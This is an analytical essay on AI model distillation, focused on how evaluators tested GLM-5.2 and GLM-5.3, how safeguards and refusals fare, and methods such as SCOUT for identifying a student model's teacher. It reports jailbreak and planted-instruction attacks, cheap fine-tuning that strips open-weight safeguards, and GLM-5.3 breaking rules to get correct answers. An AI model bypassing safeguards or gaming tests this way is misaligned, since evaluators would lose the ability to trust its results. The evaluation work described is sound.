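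A student model trained on another model's outputs doesn't acquire that model's external filter, because the filter is separate from the model that writes the answers. When the filter blocks a request, the customer may get a notice, or an answer from a weaker model, as suspected copiers of Fable do. At most, the student could learn to imitate the notice, which would then be a refusal by the student itself. The student's developer can add its own filter to a paid service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

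The common claim is therefore right about external filters, often right about refusals because developers have reason to discard them, and too strong about dispositions. Refusals and filters stop a user who openly asks for an exploit, but an inherited tendency towards caution may not, because explicit instructions can override tendencies. Dang and colleagues' student models preferred deleting things, yet most of them destroyed something in no more than 3% of trials when the prompt forbade it. An attacker could presumably override a cautious tendency in the same way, or remove it from an open-weight model by further fine-tuning. Inherited caution would do more to prevent accidents, where an agent has to choose between actions and nobody has told it which one is safe.

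## Testing a model whose skills came from elsewhere

Evaluators usually rely partly on a model's developer, who knows what went into the training and saw the skills develop. A developer that trained on a rival's outputs may be less helpful, because it got some of the skills from the rival's model, may never have looked for their limits, and has legal reasons not to discuss that model. If the weights are public, evaluators also have to consider what other people could modify the model to do.

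GLM-5.2 raises all of these difficulties. The Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released it with open weights on 16 June 2026, and outsiders soon suggested that it had learned from Claude and GPT models. Z.ai published no safety framework for it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company also published no results of its own on cyberattacks or safeguards, so most public knowledge of the model's risks comes from outside tests.

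### What CAISI and SaferAI found

The fullest public evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running properly. It then put many tests on one scale using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In its simplest form,

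odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

so a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving any given task. On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals). But it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't framed as malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI also tried to hijack it by planting instructions in the emails and documents it was reading. None of 31 published attacks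 worked, but a program that searched for new attacks had more success against it than against the American models.

According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. This is a worse result than CAISI's, but the two are compatible if SaferAI's tasks were more like the exploit-writing ones than the openly malicious requests. A model that has learned to recognise bad intentions may still help with anything that looks like ordinary technical work.

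Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Anyone can measure an open-weight student's abilities, but measuring a closed teacher's may require the developer to switch off some safeguards, as CAISI's tests of American models did. An evaluator without that access can't tell how close a student has come to its suspected teacher in the skills that matter most.

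Together, the two evaluations show that GLM-5.2 had at least this much ability and would use much of it for anyone who asked in neutral terms. They don't show where the ability came from. A model could match Opus 4.6 after training on Claude's answers, long reinforcement learning of its own, or both.

### Scores on familiar tests

A developer that buys a teacher's answers chooses the questions, and often picks ones that resemble well-known benchmarks. The student can then do well on those benchmarks without being equally good at other work. Evaluators can check for this by comparing scores on public tests with scores on tests that no developer has seen.

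Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. The table shows the percentage of test cases each model passed on PortBench and on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs. The last two columns, calculated from CAISI's scores, compare each model's odds of passing a test case with GLM-5.2's.

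| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Relative odds, public | Relative odds, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one, which makes its public score look very inflated. It trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test and 19 on the private one, but the two models' relative odds of success don't change. So whether GLM-5.2's public score looks inflated depends on the model it is compared with. Anthropic may have tuned Opus 4.8 for tests like SWE-bench, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at translating programs. Measuring inflation therefore takes several private tests, although one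 can be enough to refute a developer's claim.

Some public tests have become so easy that they don't help distinguish between strong models. On the science test GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, and all five models in the table scored within about five points of each other.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, compared many more public results. He found that GLM-5.2 tended to do worse on tests that are harder for developers to target, though he noted exceptions, such as its second place on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates running a business. He blames distillation, which he thinks makes models overperform on common and benchmark-like tasks. His explanation is plausible, because a teacher's answers cover only what the developer thought to ask. But developers can also tune a model to benchmarks without a teacher, so the pattern alone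 doesn't show that distillation caused it.

Fresh questions don't solve every testing problem. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the next model, GLM-5.3, sometimes broke the rules to get the right answer when Irregular tested it. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model reached its answers as well as count the correct ones.

### Ability below the surface

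CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, with its trained refusals in place, and calls the safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The model's ability scores are probably also closer to a minimum than a maximum, since people who download the weights can improve it in ways CAISI didn't try.

Even small changes to a prompt can affect a model's score. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to ask the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. An evaluator who hadn't found it would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

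Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes a system of specialised agents that check each other's work. With GLM-5.2, the system solved 84.8% of 1,507 tasks on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can reproduce known software flaws. With the older GLM-5.1, it had solved 84.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The system may have made up for most of what the weaker model lacked, so testing a model on its own can reveal little about what a user with good tools could do with it.

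Further training can reveal far more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. It uses the same base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically on cyber skills. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives Anthropic's results for the new model:

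| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete browser exploits, out of 410 attempts | – | 50 | 56 |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 0% | 4% | 6% |

GLM-5.2 had also completed none of the 41 browser exploits in the joint British and American tests. Yet its base model evidently had enough knowledge to support both skills after more training. Scores of zero on hard tests also call for some caution, because a model that succeeds on 2% of such tasks would still fail all of a set of 100 about 13% of the time.

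Few attackers could afford what Z.ai probably spent on that training, but some improvements are cheap. A small set of examples can add several points, as in *FACET*, and Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. Someone who downloads a student can also continue the distillation by buying harmless answers from a stronger model, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did in their chemistry experiment.

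Evaluators could reflect this by reporting what a model can do at several budgets. For an open-weight model, they might test it first with good prompts and tools, then after about $1,000 of fine-tuning, then after $100,000 of further training. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that people can trivially subvert current open-weight safeguards, so they provide tools for the cheaper tests in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. The expensive tests are harder, because a public institute would have to make a model more dangerous to learn how dangerous it could become, then keep the result secure.

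### Which safety evidence survives the change of model

The developer of a closed model can offer several reasons to think it is safe to release. Tests may show that the model lacks a dangerous skill or refuses to use it, or that the company would notice misuse or can control who has access. This evidence does not necessarily apply to a student model that learned from the closed model, even if the two give very similar answers.

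Evidence about the limits of the teacher's ability is the most likely to apply to the student too, but only if the student learned solely by copying that teacher. Once the developer adds a second teacher or reinforcement learning, the first teacher's test results are mainly useful for deciding what to test first.

A student model's refusals need fresh tests, because developers often discard the teacher's refusals before training. Measuring how closely the student's answers match the teacher's can't replace those tests. Hasan found that copying raised one student's average similarity to its teacher from 0.788 to 0.862, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, though his students remained distinguishable from their teachers. He points out that a medical assistant could keep the teacher's main answer and leave out its warnings. That would hardly affect the similarity score but could matter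 a great deal to a patient.

Even if the student has learned to refuse, its refusals may be weaker. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but other evaluators agree on the general point. UK AISI found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of recent open-weight models, and says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

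Monitoring doesn't transfer at all, because a company can monitor only requests that pass through its own servers. An evaluator who tests only Z.ai's paid service may measure safeguards that are absent when someone downloads the model and runs it themselves. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself, and it warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results.

A developer can no longer control who uses a model once it publishes the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, but this couldn't limit access after release. A teacher's developer can argue that a dangerous skill is acceptable because only trusted customers can use it, but the developer of an open-weight student with the same skill can't.

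A student may also inherit its teacher's general caution or recklessness, so evaluators should test how it behaves as an agent when nobody tells it which action is safe. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between models working as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

These differences matter for Europe's rules on outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the EU's Code of Practice as requiring companies that sign it to have independent evaluators assess their models, unless they can't find any or a model is "already proven comparably safe". A student's developer might want to use its teacher as the comparison. That should require evidence about the student's own refusals, the safeguards around it and how people will access it, because similar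 answers don't show that the two models match in any of these ways. Under the Code, evaluators should also get the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, which is the right version to test if anyone will be able to produce it themselves.

### Identifying the teacher

The public evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 learned from American models, but there is little of it. Mowshowitz is confident that it learned from Claude, because it often calls itself Claude and writes like it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested it had learned from both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. In September the US agencies accused six companies, including Z.ai, of copying, though the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) says their most significant accusations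 were against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Anthropic's figures for Zhipu can't answer the question. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, the collection began no earlier than 15 June, the day before Zhipu released GLM-5.2's weights. The exchanges could then have helped to train GLM-5.3, but not GLM-5.2.

If another developer's model calls itself Claude, that seems to be a sign that it was trained on Claude's outputs. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured distillation by looking for contradictions in what models said about their own identity and by comparing how similar different models' answers were. By this measure, most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. The result for Doubao fits reports that ByteDance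 banned GPT-generated training text in 2023.

But Lee and colleagues also found higher scores for base models than for post-trained models, the opposite of what one would expect if deliberate copying mostly happens in post-training. Base models learn from web text that includes many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name, so they can pick up another model's identity without anyone deliberately training them on its outputs. Post-training may lower the score by teaching the model its own name. The score therefore reflects both deliberate copying and ordinary exposure, and a developer can hide the most obvious sign of copying by correcting what the model calls itself.

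A newer method ignores names and looks at grammar. In September 2026, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, introduced SCOUT, which needs only text from the suspected student and a list of possible teachers. It works like this:

1. Ask the student and every candidate teacher the same questions, normally 200.
2. Replace each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and count every run of three to five.
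3. Average each candidate's counts into a profile, and drop the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates.
4. Measure the distance between each of the student's answers and each profile.
5. Correct that distance for how close other models usually come to the same candidate.

The correction matters because some models write in a style that resembles everyone's. For student S and candidate T, the score is

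Z(S, T) = (1/N) Σ [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T)

Here δᵢ is the distance on question i, μᵢ is the average distance of the other candidates from T on the same question, σ is how widely those distances vary, and N is the number of questions. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher. If the second-lowest score is too close to the lowest, SCOUT does not identify a teacher.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from DeepSeek-R1's students. Other groups had trained all 12 further, ten of them without any more of R1's text. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher every time. In a separate experiment with small students, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, so any teacher SCOUT named would be wrong.

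| Method | R1 descendants identified, maths questions | R1 descendants identified, conversation | False accusations, maths | False accusations, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Grammar classifier (PoS Templates) | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Language model as judge (Solar) | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Word probabilities (DistillDetect) | 12 of 12 | 0 or 4 of 12, depending on the question set | 3 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

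DistillDetect also needs a copy of the student from before the distillation, which an outsider rarely has. In another comparison, the researchers gave it a copy from after the distillation instead, and it identified only 3 of the 12 descendants on the maths questions.

SCOUT's results are impressive, but they don't yet support a public accusation. It made no false accusations among 19 students, but that is compatible with a true false-accusation rate of up to about 15%. With the real teacher on the list, SCOUT missed one of the 19 maths students and four of the 19 conversation students. In maths, its correct decisions also fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76 when the researchers set its threshold without examples from the teacher in question.

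GLM-5.2 would be a harder case than any of these. The list of candidate teachers would need to include several Claude Opus models, and SCOUT becomes much worse at naming the exact teacher when the candidates are closely related. It might identify the teacher as a Claude model without distinguishing Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.8. If GLM-5.2 learned from two companies' models, a method that names one teacher could miss the other, although Jang and colleagues found traces of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a model trained on the two.

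The experiments also leave the problem of AI text on the web unsolved. SCOUT correctly found no sign of R1 in the two Qwen base models the students were built on. But Alibaba released those base models in 2024, before R1 existed, so their training data couldn't have included R1's text from the web. A fairer test would use a recent base model whose training data included plenty of a candidate's public text but no answers bought from it.

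Failing to find a teacher also doesn't prove that a developer didn't use one. Jang and colleagues show that further fine-tuning can erase the signal, and they haven't tested SCOUT against developers who try to hide their teacher. They recommend using SCOUT alongside other evidence of a model's origin. The most obvious such evidence is the account records held by the teacher's owner, but outsiders can't check those.

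### Whether developers should have to name their teachers

If Z.ai named the models whose outputs GLM-5.2 was trained on, evaluators could test first for those models' known weaknesses. They could also avoid using those models to grade its answers. CAISI, like many evaluators, used language models to grade whether GLM-5.2 had complied with harmful requests. A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that a model trained on Claude will tend to be wrong where Claude is wrong. If so, a Claude model grading that model's answers could miss the mistakes they share.

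A description of the purchased text would help evaluators even more than the teacher's name. If they know only that a student learned from Claude, they can infer little about its ability to write exploits. They could decide where to spend their time if they knew whether the training included 20,000 successful attacks or none. A list of the questions would also let them see which benchmarks the developer had aimed at and write new tests unlike those.

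But compulsory disclosure would have the same weakness as rules that count the teacher's compute, because developers who broke a rival's terms would have good reason not to name the rival's model. Naming it might also invite American sanctions, and methods like SCOUT can't yet catch omissions reliably. Honest developers could have to list many models, since most use several to write, clean or grade data, and they could fairly object that the list reveals their training recipe.

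Disclosing the teacher could also make evaluators careless. They might test a student model less because its teacher was well tested, even though the student's refusals, safeguards and access rules may all be different. Evaluators also don't need to know the teacher to test whether a model can write working exploits.

Telling evaluators in confidence about training on other models' outputs would protect trade secrets and reduce the legal risk. But Z.ai is unlikely to trust CAISI with such an admission, because CAISI is part of the government that accuses Z.ai of copying. An evaluator outside government might have a better chance of learning about the training if it could promise not to pass the information on.
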